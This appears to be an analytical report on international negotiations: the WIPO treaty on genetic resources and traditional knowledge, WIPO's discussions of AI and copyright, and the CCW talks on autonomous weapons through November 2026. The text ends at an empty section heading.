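The treaty requires its parties to ask patent applicants for the country of origin of the genetic resources behind an invention. An applicant who does not know the country must give the source, such as a seed bank. Applicants who used associated traditional knowledge must name the people or community that provided it or, failing that, the source. Applicants who know none of this must submit a declaration saying so. Patent offices do not have to verify the answers.

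The duty applies only if the invention depends on the specific properties of the resource or on the traditional knowledge. For example, a company that tests a new drug on laboratory mice does not have to trace where the mice came from.

Disclosure can help an examiner find earlier uses that show an invention is not new. A community can also learn from it that a patent exists and ask for a share of the income. Disclosure does not require consent. Under the treaty, the hoodia applicants would have had to name South Africa, but perhaps not the San. Botanists had published accounts of the San's use of the plant by the 1930s, so the applicants might have been able to cite a book as their source.

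### Colombia's proposal and the words "legally binding"

In 1999, while members were preparing the treaty on patent formalities, Colombia proposed requiring patent applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources and traditional knowledge. The proposal caused an impasse. Director General Kamil Idris suggested a separate committee as a compromise, and the General Assembly created the IGC in 2000. The patent talks could then go ahead without Colombia's requirement, which helps explain why developing countries refused a similar split in the patent committee five years later.

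The IGC spent its early years on surveys and studies. In 2005 the European Union proposed mandatory disclosure of the country of origin or source. Penalties for wrong information would fall outside patent law, so that the patent itself would survive. The United States opposed any mandatory requirement.

By 2009 developing countries were losing patience. The African Group asked the IGC to deliver the text of an "internationally legally binding" instrument by 2011 and to recommend a date for a diplomatic conference. The United States and some other developed countries would not accept the word "binding". After mediation by New Zealand's ambassador, Ian McKinnon, the General Assembly dropped the word but ordered "text-based negotiations" on an "international legal instrument (or instruments)".

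Goss calls this a seismic shift because the IGC moved from studying the problem to drafting rules. The compromise also postponed the argument about legal force, which continues in the talks on traditional knowledge.

### Genetic resources first

From 2010 the IGC had three separate drafts on genetic resources, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions. Each state could insert its own wording, so the drafts filled with brackets. In 2014 members could not agree on a work programme, and the committee did not meet the following year.

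Most developing countries wanted to settle all three texts before adopting any. Goss thought this strategy could never work, and noticed that the states obstructing the talks also supported it. By 2018 the genetic resources draft had narrowed to two approaches. The United States, Japan and South Korea wanted voluntary measures, mainly databases that examiners could search. Most other members wanted mandatory disclosure, which more than thirty national and regional laws already required in some form. Switzerland, later joined by Australia, led a small cross-regional group, which several EU countries supported.

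He decided to focus on this draft. In June 2018 a panel of experts found a possible compromise, under which disclosure would apply only to patents and a later review would consider other rights. Many members accepted it, but the United States blocked consensus on the revised text. The like-minded countries, a large alliance of developing states, asked that the decision record the majority's position, as Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported.

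### The chair's text

After the American objection, Goss told the committee that he would write a chair's text, which he finished in April 2019. Because the text belonged to the chair, no delegation could change it without his consent, so it did not fill with brackets.

Before the committee saw the text, he presented it to EU governments in Brussels and to African delegations in Pretoria. Both groups accepted it as a basis for negotiation. The IGC then made it a working document alongside the bracketed draft. In January 2020 he met officials of the US patent office and American industry representatives, but the pandemic soon stopped face-to-face talks.

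His own government, Australia's, saw little chance of a treaty and at one point wanted him to step down. It later supported his renomination but would not pay for his work. A rival candidate appeared only on the last day for nominations. Members then agreed that he would chair one more session, in early 2022, and hand over to a successor.

Goss writes that opponents "orchestrated" his removal to prevent a diplomatic conference. He does not name them or cite documents, so this is his interpretation. At its next session, in June 2022, the committee could not agree on which text to use and sent the General Assembly only a factual report. But it had also failed to agree in June 2018, when Goss chaired it.

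### The votes of July 2022

At the General Assembly the following month, 52 members proposed technical help for Ukraine's intellectual property system after the Russian invasion. Russia objected, and members took the unusual step of voting, more than once. The African Group saw an opportunity, because if voting was now acceptable, developing countries might have enough votes to convene a conference on genetic resources.

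The group proposed holding two diplomatic conferences by 2024, one on genetic resources and one on the design treaty that the EU and other rich countries wanted. The Assembly adopted the proposal by consensus. According to Goss, it did so partly to end the voting and avoid delaying aid to Ukraine. The Assembly chose Goss's 2019 text as the starting draft.

He concludes that "unrelated geopolitical events broke the deadlock". The war explains the timing, but the African Group's package also mattered, because it gave each side a conference it wanted. The conference also needed a draft the EU could accept as a starting point, and one existed by 2022.

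Delegates held several preparatory meetings in 2023. No country was able to host the conference, so it opened in Geneva on 13 May 2024. Goss says that delegations spent the first days repeating old positions and settled most of the main articles in the second week. On 23 May, talks had still not started several hours after the scheduled time. The AFP report *Uncertainty clouds UN talks on biopiracy treaty* (2024) identified penalties as a sticking point between developing and developed countries. Delegates negotiated the last two questions, how to revise the treaty and how many states had to join for it to take effect, into the early morning of the final day. The conference's Brazilian president, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, resolved them with a compromise proposal.

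### What states gave up

| Issue | Broader demand | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Rights covered | All intellectual property rights | Patents only |
| Link to the invention | Any use of the resource | The invention must depend on its specific properties |
| Information | Evidence of consent and benefit-sharing | Origin or source |
| Genetic data and derivatives | Covered | Left out, for a later review |
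| Penalty after grant | Revocation | No revocation for non-disclosure alone, unless there was fraudulent intent |

Several developing countries already allowed revocation for non-disclosure, and Brazil had argued for including it. Developed countries replied that a patent owner and its investors need to know that a missing statement will not invalidate the patent years later. Under the treaty, a country must normally give applicants a chance to correct an omission before it imposes penalties. It can fine them, but it can revoke the patent only if they acted with fraudulent intent. A patent can still be invalidated on ordinary grounds, for example because the invention was not new.

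The hoodia case partly supports the limit. The San's 2003 agreement gave them a share of income from the patent, and there would have been no royalties to share if a court had revoked it. But the threat of losing a patent is probably a company's strongest reason to disclose carefully, and fraudulent intent is hard to prove.

Down To Earth (2024), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that legal experts had criticised the draft in 2023 for failing to address biopiracy through patents. They also objected that it left out digital sequence information, which is genetic data that a company can download without handling the plant. AI may make this omission more important. At an event reported by the WHO (2026), Margo Bagley, a law professor who had advised Goss as chair, said that AI could speed up drug discovery from traditional medicine but make it harder to trace what knowledge holders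 contributed.

The United States, Japan and South Korea opposed a mandatory disclosure requirement for years, with support from the pharmaceutical, biotechnology and crop industries. They argued that new requirements would delay patents and make them less certain, and that databases would prevent wrongly granted patents more directly. The treaty's narrow trigger and limit on revocation address much of the concern about certainty, but the objection of principle remains. Briefly's *The WIPO Treaty on Genetic Resources*, an opinion piece, quotes Coke Stewart, then acting head of the US patent office, as rejecting disclosure duties "that do not relate to patentability". This objection is right in many cases, because an invention based on a stolen plant can still be new and useful.

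Industry could gain from a common rule, since national laws differ widely. But the South Centre's *The WIPO Diplomatic Conference for a Treaty on Intellectual Property Genetic Resources* (2024) described the treaty's purpose as setting a minimum standard for disclosure. If countries remain free to ask for more, companies will still face different rules, and their firm protection will be the treaty's limit on revoking patents.

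The opponents still let the conference adopt the treaty by consensus, which risked little because they did not have to join it. According to the same opinion piece, the United States, Japan, South Korea and India have not signed it.

### Fifteen ratifications and the filing system

The treaty needs 15 parties to enter into force. Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru had joined by July 2026, according to the Ottawa law professor Chidi Oguamanam in ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026). He saw no strong interest yet among industrialised countries. Australia has signed, as have Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria. In February 2025, Australia counted 39 signatories.

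Signatories also have to consider how the treaty fits with the PCT, WIPO's patent filing system, which limits what national offices can demand beyond its own requirements. In February 2025 WIPO's secretariat put possible changes before the PCT's working group. Egypt told the group that the PCT and the new treaty conflicted and asked for a rule that would let applicants disclose when they first file, according to statements published in *WIPO Debate Stalls Over Including the Genetic Resources Treaty* (Izquierdo, Misto and Jawara).

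Canada, France, Japan, Norway, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom called the discussion premature. An agreed statement in the treaty invites its parties to ask the PCT's assembly to consider amendments, and the more natural reading supports waiting, since the treaty was not yet in force. Norway has required disclosure since 2004, so not every country that wanted to wait opposed the idea.

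Mexico and Colombia, which spoke for most of the Latin American and Caribbean group, answered that PCT amendments take a long time. Colombia added that governments needed to know what changes to expect so that they could ratify. If governments wait for the PCT rules before ratifying, while PCT members wait for 15 ratifications before changing the rules, both steps will be slow. Namibia, speaking for the African Group, may have made agreement harder by asking for PCT rules on consent and benefit-sharing, which the genetic resources treaty does not require.

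The chair closed the item without agreement. Brazil appealed, which required an immediate vote. Too few delegations were present to hold one, and the chair suspended the meeting indefinitely. At the July 2026 Assembly, the United States was still leading the opposition to PCT amendments, according to ABS Canada.

### Knowledge and cultural expressions

An agreement on traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions would affect existing law much more than disclosure does. Most developing countries and Indigenous representatives want a *sui generis* right, one created specially for this purpose, that would let a community refuse or license the use of its knowledge. Most developed countries prefer measures within existing law, such as a list of Indigenous symbols that companies cannot register as trademarks. The European Union (2025) wants any instrument to be non-binding.

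A new right raises difficult questions about knowledge that is already public, such as the San's published use of hoodia. The IGC has discussed a tiered approach, which would give more control over secret or sacred knowledge than over knowledge that has spread widely. According to Goss, members are close to agreeing on definitions, but the drafts he examined still had four versions each of the objectives and the scope of protection.

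The current mandate, set out in WIPO's *Report on the Intergovernmental Committee on Intellectual Property and Genetic Resources* (2025), provides for three sessions in 2026 and 2027 and rules out new norms on genetic resources. In July 2027 the General Assembly will decide whether to convene a diplomatic conference, continue the talks, or do both. The decision will depend partly on how far members agree on the objectives, scope and legal nature of an instrument.

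Members left the drafts unchanged at the session of 4 to 13 March 2026. WIPO's *IGC 52 Summary* (2026) records four information-sharing sessions and an American proposal for a questionnaire on *sui generis* laws. *Talks on protection of traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions stalled* (Namboodiri, 2026), a Third World Network report, adds that the African Group considered the information sessions a breach of the mandate, which bars extra activities from delaying the negotiations. The information sessions took up the first three days. Group B and the EU found them useful and wanted more.

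Members also disagreed over whether to keep brackets around "Peoples" in "Indigenous Peoples", though the 2024 treaty uses the term without them. The plural matters because international law recognises a right of self-determination for peoples. Only two Indigenous representatives had funding to attend, because the voluntary fund for their travel had run out. China said nobody needed to wait another 25 years for a treaty.

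The next session, from 16 to 25 September 2026, went better. Munoz Tellez (2026) reports in *The WIPO Negotiations on the Protection of Traditional Knowledge and Traditional Cultural Expressions* that members agreed on changes to both drafts, including new wording for the objectives. She credits growing agreement among the African, Asia-Pacific and Latin American groups. This progress could help meet the mandate's test on objectives, but agreeing on the instrument's legal nature will be harder because the EU wants it to be non-binding.

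### Goss's five lessons

Goss draws five lessons from the negotiations, and since he wrote the text he praises, each needs checking against other evidence.

He argues that a negotiation needs a champion, and the drafting history supports him. The committee had produced a bracketed text that members could not finish, and his draft replaced it. But members decided to convene a conference after he had lost the chair, on a proposal from the African Group. In *Genetic Resources and Traditional Knowledge Treaty*, Wend Wendland now calls for a group of countries, "Friends of the GRATK Treaty", to bring the treaty into force. That seems a better plan than relying on one person, whom opponents can replace.

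He also recommends meetings that help delegates understand one another's positions. The informal meetings of 2023 probably helped, but by then delegates had a conference to prepare for. The current talks have no conference date. ABS Canada describes information sessions as a delaying tactic, while developed countries say they need the sessions in order to negotiate. Such meetings seem to work best once states have committed to an outcome.

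On timing and balance, he advises building support for a text that serves a critical mass of members. EU and African support kept his draft alive until 2022. The conference changed little in the main articles, which he cites as proof that the draft was balanced, but the changes it did make were to the trigger and the penalties, the two most disputed points. His supporters were numerous enough to adopt a treaty but have not yet brought it into force, and several of the largest patent-filing countries have not joined.

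Good evidence supports the advice to negotiate one subject at a time, because the IGC adopted nothing while all three texts had to move together. But the remaining subjects can then lose momentum. At the July 2026 Assembly, countries, most of them developing, regretted that this had happened to the talks on the other two subjects. Libraries had a similar experience after the treaty for blind readers was adopted.

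Goss's own plan for the remaining talks does not follow this advice very closely. He proposes merging traditional knowledge and cultural expressions into one instrument because communities do not separate them. Knowledge Ecology International told the July 2026 Assembly that two instruments would be more manageable, since the issues and rights involved differ significantly. Two instruments would fit his advice better, though some Indigenous communities may find the division artificial.

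Finally, he says negotiations depend on trust and personal relationships, which is the hardest of his lessons to test. He credits a last informal meeting in Namibia with building relationships that mattered at the conference, and he attributes the hard bargaining over the treaty's assembly to a lack of trust. But nine months after the conference adopted the treaty, delegations could not agree even to start work on the PCT rules. The United States also opposed mandatory disclosure before, during and after his time as chair, despite the consultations in Washington that he found productive.

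## Artificial intelligence on WIPO's agenda

The IGC spent nine years on surveys and studies before the General Assembly told it to negotiate a text. WIPO's discussions of artificial intelligence are still at that earlier stage, and no WIPO committee has a mandate to negotiate rules on AI. The discussions began with a public meeting in September 2019 and have since led to an issues paper, several information sessions, a study and a two-day forum.

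### The legal questions

Generative AI systems produce text, images or music after learning patterns from very large collections of existing works. To train one, a developer normally has to copy those works, and copyright restricts copying.

Suppose a company in California trains a chatbot on text from the internet, including Kenyan school textbooks, and students in Brazil use it to study. American law governs the copying, and Brazilian law probably governs what the chatbot shows the students. The Kenyan publisher would have to sue abroad for either claim.

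The publisher would first ask whether the company needed permission. If it did, or if the law allowed copying but required payment, someone would have to work out what one textbook is worth among millions of works. The publisher cannot make a claim unless it knows its books were in the training data, so rights holders also want transparency rules.

A separate question is whether an AI system can be an author or an inventor. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this for patents by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor in applications around the world. The European Patent Office, the UK Supreme Court and a US appeals court refused to accept a machine as inventor. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine applications in depth. National authorities have largely agreed on this question without a treaty, but they differ widely on AI training.

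### Talks outside the committees

The 2019 meeting was the first in a series that WIPO called the Conversation on Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence. Companies, academics and campaigners took part alongside governments. In December 2019 the secretariat published a draft issues paper for comment, and in May 2020 it published a revised version.

The paper consisted mostly of questions, such as whether using protected works for machine learning without permission should count as infringement, whether the law should make an exception for it, and how anyone would detect unauthorised use. It gave no answers, and the Conversation could not draft rules because it was not a committee of member states. WIPO later widened the series to "frontier technologies" in general.

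At the July 2026 Assemblies, Daren Tang divided WIPO's work on AI into dialogue among governments, technical infrastructure, operational tools and capacity building, according to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure*. None of these activities is a negotiation.

The infrastructure work includes a new forum, the AI Infrastructure Interchange, where creators, rights holders and AI developers discuss technical systems that might help them, such as tools for tracking works. When WIPO staff presented it to the SCCR in December 2025, the International Publishers Association reported that the forum would not set policy or legal standards. WIPO planned to launch it in March 2026.

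The Global Forum on IP and AI, which falls under the dialogue heading, met in Geneva on 9 and 10 November 2026. WIPO's *Global Forum on IP and AI* (2026) lists its subject as legal and policy questions across all intellectual property rights, a range no single committee could cover. Wang's *First Global Forum on IP and AI Focuses on New Governance Challenges* (2026), a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that participants also discussed AI's wider effects on innovation. The forum does not appear to have adopted any conclusions.

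The patent committee (SCP) has also limited itself to sharing information. The secretariat gave it a background paper on patents and emerging technologies in 2019 and a paper on AI and inventorship in 2023. Members can easily accept the committee's planned sessions on AI in patent examination because they concern how patent offices work, not which inventions deserve a patent.

### Under "Other Matters"

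The copyright committee (SCCR) has come closest to considering AI rules. Digital copyright has been on its agenda since December 2015, but always under "Other Matters". In the early years the main concern was how much streaming services paid musicians. Generative AI later became part of the same topic.

The agenda heading a subject falls under affects how much time it gets. Broadcasting and exceptions have their own agenda items and take up the first days of a session. In May 2026 "Other Matters" contained eight topics, including theatre directors' rights and copyright in technical standards, and the committee reached digital copyright on the fourth day of five. The International Publishers Association reports that the "revised schedule" that day caused some confusion, with delegates speaking to the wrong agenda items.

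The committee does spend a fair amount of time on AI presentations. It asked for an information session in April 2025, held it in December, and asked for another, which took place in May 2026. The May session lasted about four hours and had 13 invited speakers. Officials from India, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam described their governments' plans, and lawyers reviewed court cases in India, China, the United States and Europe.

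Speakers from publishing, music, visual arts, news media and film gave the industry's view. Brian Wafawarowa, a South African publisher whose company has moved into educational and legal technology, warned that a copyright exception for AI training could let competitors use his books to undermine his business. The publishers' report does not list AI developers among the sectors represented in that part of the day.

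Sylvie Forbin closed the session by asking delegates to stay open to identifying "if and at what juncture" cooperation might be timely. This was a very cautious remark for a senior official to make after seven years of meetings.

### The Latin American and Indonesian proposals

GRULAC has continued to raise the subject. It presented a work plan on digital copyright in April 2024 and a revised version in December 2025. El Salvador, speaking for the group, told the May 2026 session that the plan was not meant to establish binding rules. The group wanted the work to lead to a guide to good practice covering the use of works, performances and recordings in generative AI, transparency in contracts, and fair payment.

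Indonesia's proposal for a binding instrument on digital royalties is more ambitious. An Indonesian songwriter whose song becomes popular on a streaming service in Brazil may be paid through a chain of platforms and collecting societies in several countries, each with its own rules. Pakistan supported the proposal in WIPO's *Statements* (2025), citing transparency, equitable pay and consistent royalty frameworks across borders. Qatar supported continuing to study it, provided it respected national policies.

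Streaming royalties are simpler to work out than payment for AI training. A streaming service counts how often it plays each song and can divide royalties accordingly, but a language model keeps no comparable record of how much each book contributed to an answer. An instrument designed for streaming would therefore settle few of the questions about AI, though it could establish that foreign creators should receive a share.

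The publishers' association reports that member states had mixed reactions to Indonesia's draft elements in May. The committee agreed only to continue discussing both proposals at its next session.

### The study on AI training

The SCCR's clearest decision on AI so far came in December 2025, at the end of a session in which talks ran until two in the morning. The committee asked the secretariat to study how countries regulate the relationship between AI training and copyright, and how they handle permission, enforcement and payment.

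According to the chair's summary, preparing the requested study "does not imply any commitment on the Work Plan", meaning GRULAC's plan. States that opposed the plan could therefore accept the study without conceding anything. For much the same reason, members of the patent committee had agreed that a report it received in 2008 would contain no conclusions.

Daniel Gervais, a law professor, is leading the work. He introduced a panel on licensing and remuneration at the same December session. In May he told delegates what the study would cover. They set aside time for a substantive discussion at the session of 30 November to 4 December 2026, where they also planned to exchange information on their countries' laws.

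The study's findings and the committee's response had not been widely reported by 5 December. The study's description of national laws would not commit anyone, but how it classified those laws could matter. GRULAC could quote it in support of fair remuneration if it presented payment as the usual condition for training, while governments that see no need for common rules could quote it if it described several equally legitimate approaches.

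GRULAC has so far gained little else. In May it asked for support for its plan, for a study of how laws deal with AI, and for a standing agenda item on digital copyright. It has won agreement only for the study, which was already under way.

### Brazil's bid for agenda time

Before the May session adopted its agenda, Brazil proposed dropping the broadcasting treaty after another failure and giving the time to digital copyright and AI. It said two "remnants of the pre-digital age" took up more than half of the committee's programme, and one of them had made no progress for at least two decades. The chair noted the concern and adopted the agenda unchanged.

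Brazil targeted only the broadcasting treaty and reaffirmed its support for work on exceptions, which it called a major element of WIPO's Development Agenda. But if the broadcasting treaty were dropped, the African Group would lose its leverage in the exceptions talks.

Japan and the European Union both want the broadcasting treaty and could block its removal from the agenda. Keeping only the agreed parts of the text, as Canada has suggested, would be a less drastic way to free up time. In December 2025 Canada said this would let the committee move on to other urgent subjects, but did not name them.

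Brazil has a good case about the use of time, but more time may not produce an agreement on AI, since two days of discussion a year have not produced one on broadcasting.

### Where the groups stand

Developed countries have been willing to talk about AI but reluctant to organise the work around a goal. In April 2024 Group B stressed how much time the existing standing items needed, according to an International Publishers Association report. The United States preferred to rely on existing treaties and national or regional solutions.

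The European Union told the General Assembly in 2025 that it welcomed further exchange of information on copyright and AI. It again spoke of exchanging views in its statement for the May 2026 session, published by the Council of the EU (2026). The EU needs a WIPO rule less than most members do because it already has its own rules. An EU directive of 2019 lets companies copy works for data mining unless the owner objects, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

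The African Group's priorities are broadcasting and exceptions, and a third negotiation would compete with both. Exceptions and AI also overlap, since a research exception could determine whether a university may train a model on the books in its library. Wafawarowa's warning shows that some publishers already connect the two.

At the 2025 Assembly, the Asia and Pacific Group supported more information sessions but asked for a balanced workload, according to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Excerpts from Delegation Statements on the SCCR at the 2025 General Assembly*. The group would find it hard to say much more because its members include Indonesia, which wants a binding instrument.

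### Rights holders and AI companies

Rights holders have been much more visible in these meetings than AI companies. In May they warned about broad exceptions for training, particularly in educational and professional publishing. The international federation of licensing bodies, IFRRO, then commissioned a study from the copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati, which it released in October 2026. Albanese (2026), in *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues*, says the study combines legal and market analysis with a survey of nearly 2,000 respondents. The federation has a financial interest in the result because its members earn their income from licences.

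Biga (2026) makes the case for easier access in *The Battle for Data*, a brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels research group, that Meta paid for. He argues that countries with strict rules give up the chance to develop models that understand their own languages and cultures. He favours the European opt-out, provided owners can state their objections in a standard machine-readable form. He points out that copyright would still apply to a trained system's output, so owners would keep some protection even if training were free.

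Biga's argument about local models deserves attention from developing countries. A strict law in Kenya would bind a Kenyan start-up, but it would not stop the Californian company from copying Kenyan textbooks in California. The start-up would bear the cost of the law, and the publisher would still have to sue abroad. The example also strengthens the argument for an international rule, but the brief does not need that argument because it compares national rules.

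A study for the European Parliament by the economist Christian Peukert is less favourable to opt-outs. According to PYMNTS, an American trade publication, it found that relying on voluntary licences could leave developers with high costs and too little data, partly because owners would opt out. But exceptions without payment could weaken the incentive to create new works, so the study favoured royalties. Under an obligation to pay, owners would receive money but lose the power to refuse, which is closer to what GRULAC and Indonesia want than to what either the publishers or Meta want.

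### Courts and national laws

Governments and judges are meanwhile answering the training question separately.

| Place | Rule on copying works to train AI |
|---|---|
| European Union | Allowed for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right (2019 directive) |
| Japan | Allowed for data analysis unless it unreasonably harms the owner (2018 law) |
| United States | Courts decide under fair use; trial judges reached different conclusions in 2025 |
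| United Kingdom | Permission usually needed for copying done in the country |
| India | A government committee proposed a compulsory licence with royalties in December 2025 |

Even the European rule is in dispute. A Hungarian news publisher, Like Company, sued Google over chatbot answers that resembled its articles. The case is the first on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's top court. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026 (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company*, 2026). The court does not have to follow the opinion, but its judgment will bind courts in all 27 member states.

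The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considered licensing, transparency and a copyright exception for AI training. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the government left it to the courts to decide whether British law can apply to models trained abroad. In the main case so far, Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court ruled in November 2025 that the model was not itself an infringing copy, and Getty appealed.

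The International Association for the Protection of Intellectual Property, a body of practitioners, received 39 reports on AI training from its national groups and independent members in 2025. *Summary Report on “Copyright and AI” (SQ 295)* (Henry, 2025) says that a clear majority of the groups wanted harmonised rules because AI systems work across borders. But agreeing that common rules are needed is easier than agreeing on the rules themselves. Rich countries agreed in 2004 that patent law needed a common grace period, and they still do not have one.

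### How AI compares with the older subjects

AI is following the older pattern in several respects. Broadcasting, exceptions and genetic resources were each discussed for eight or nine years before the General Assembly gave instructions for a text. Digital copyright has been discussed for eleven years without such instructions, although only the most recent discussions have been about generative AI. AI is being studied without commitments, as has happened in the patent committee, and it is still waiting for a standing agenda item because the older talks have not finished.

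The law outside WIPO is changing faster for AI than for library copyright exceptions, which have developed slowly, country by country. Libraries could keep their collections while they waited for a treaty, but AI companies have already copied works and sold access to models trained on them. They are also signing licences with large publishers and record companies. These deals may give large owners what they want without WIPO and leave smaller ones, many of them in developing countries, to seek WIPO's help.

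Existing national disclosure laws gave supporters of the genetic resources treaty something to build on, but those laws took broadly the same approach. On AI training, the EU, Japan and the United States have started from three different rules, and companies in each are investing on the basis of the local one. If an international rule required payment, at least Japan would have to change its law. GRULAC's guide would not require any country to change its law, which makes it easier to accept, but it would give the Kenyan publisher no new claim against the company in California.

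## Autonomous weapons talks under the consensus rule

WIPO's members have no mandate to negotiate on AI, but governments in another specialist UN forum have been discussing one use of it since 2013, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026 they agreed to write an "instrument" on these weapons by 2028, but did not decide whether it will be binding. Like WIPO's committees, they decide by consensus.

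### A convention made of protocols

The CCW is a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its rules on weapons are in separate agreements called protocols. The five existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

A protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Governments adopted that protocol in 1995, before any army had used such lasers in battle, which shows that CCW parties can act early. But few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, and many now want autonomous drones.

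CCW parties hold a review conference about every five years and shorter meetings in between. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes because delegations skipped the general debate, according to the *CCW Report* published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. A group of governmental experts (GGE) does most of the detailed work. Despite its name, the group is open to all parties, and campaigners and academics can observe. It works much like a WIPO committee, except that WIPO's rules allow a majority vote as a last resort and CCW parties don't have that option.

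### From expert meetings to an agreed text

The 2013 mandate only asked the chair to convene an informal meeting "to discuss the questions" these technologies raise, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met once a year from 2014 to 2016, and the December 2016 review conference set up the GGE.

In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, which affirm that international humanitarian law, the rules on how armies may fight, applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles are not binding and do not define the weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, which appears to describe that year's talks, blames the two countries for resisting references to human control.

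Supporters of a treaty sought a negotiating mandate at the next review conference, in December 2021, and failed. The conference gave the GGE ten more days of meetings and instructed it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, said this fell "shockingly short" of what was needed.

In 2023 the parties gave the group its first three-year mandate, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", preferably by the end of 2025. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group and in 2024 introduced a "rolling text", which he revised as delegations commented. The December 2025 version, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), came with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

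That condition caused problems because the rolling text, unlike Ian Goss's chair's text at WIPO, stayed open to changes from any CCW party until the last day. The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, and Austria complained soon afterwards that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the table at the last minute. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, records the complaint and in den Bosch's view that the text was "a monumental result".

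### What the experts agreed

The report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without the operator intervening. It excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing.

An army might send a drone to patrol a valley for six hours and attack any armoured vehicle it recognises. The drone counts as an autonomous weapon because nobody decides which vehicle it will hit or when. If a soldier picks out a tank on a screen and fires a guided missile at it, the missile is not an autonomous weapon, even though software steers it.

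The experts said the army should keep the drone under a responsible human chain of command and set suitable limits on the area, the length of the patrol and the kinds of target. Where feasible, someone should be able to call the drone off. The army should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, told the parties that this only confirmed general principles of existing law. It wanted a protocol banning autonomous weapons that target people and autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. According to the ICRC, the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped from the final text.

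The agreed description is nevertheless useful because it gives CCW parties, including the main military powers, a common account of which weapons they are discussing. Their remaining disagreement is over whether those weapons need new law. Broadcasting negotiators at WIPO, by contrast, have argued for two decades about what their treaty would protect.

### Who wanted what

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. In a working paper of 13 November, they argued that the remaining questions should be settled during the negotiations instead of repeating old discussions. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also called for a binding instrument.

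Support grew during the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them CCW parties. Midway through the review conference, it published a new count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news site Jurist describes the 98 more loosely, as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Even so, most governments at the conference probably wanted to start negotiations.

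The United States preferred a nonbinding text. In its paper of 4 November, it argued that states could update such a text as technology changed and apply it at once, without waiting for ratifications. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Treaties are slow to amend, so the point about updating is fair. The point about speed is weaker, because the United States proposed to finish a first version only by the end of 2029 and to report in 2031.

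Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law was sufficient, that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It also called the CCW the best place to discuss the subject and said that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive. Because the CCW works by consensus, a government that opposes new rules can block them there and has good reason to prefer it.

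China took a less open position. It told the same meeting that it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted "a mutually acceptable mandate", and it abstained on the UN General Assembly's resolution on the subject in October. Israel, which has long argued that existing law is adequate, voted against the resolution, along with the United States, Russia, North Korea and Belarus.

Some American allies also gave priority to keeping the major powers in the talks. Britain wanted to "preserve the consensus" reached in September. Japan said in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, but it asked for effective rules instead of binding ones.

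### The night of 20 November

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked its agenda the same day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they kept working on the mandate.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The decisive meetings were closed, so some details rest on what delegates told him. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets around the proposal's operative parts.

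Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions. On Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood. Later drafts changed this to a "protocol", then to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

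The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", but did not name them (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) includes an extract that lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate for a binding ban. According to Løvold, Russia played the larger part in the final hours, when its delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

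### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

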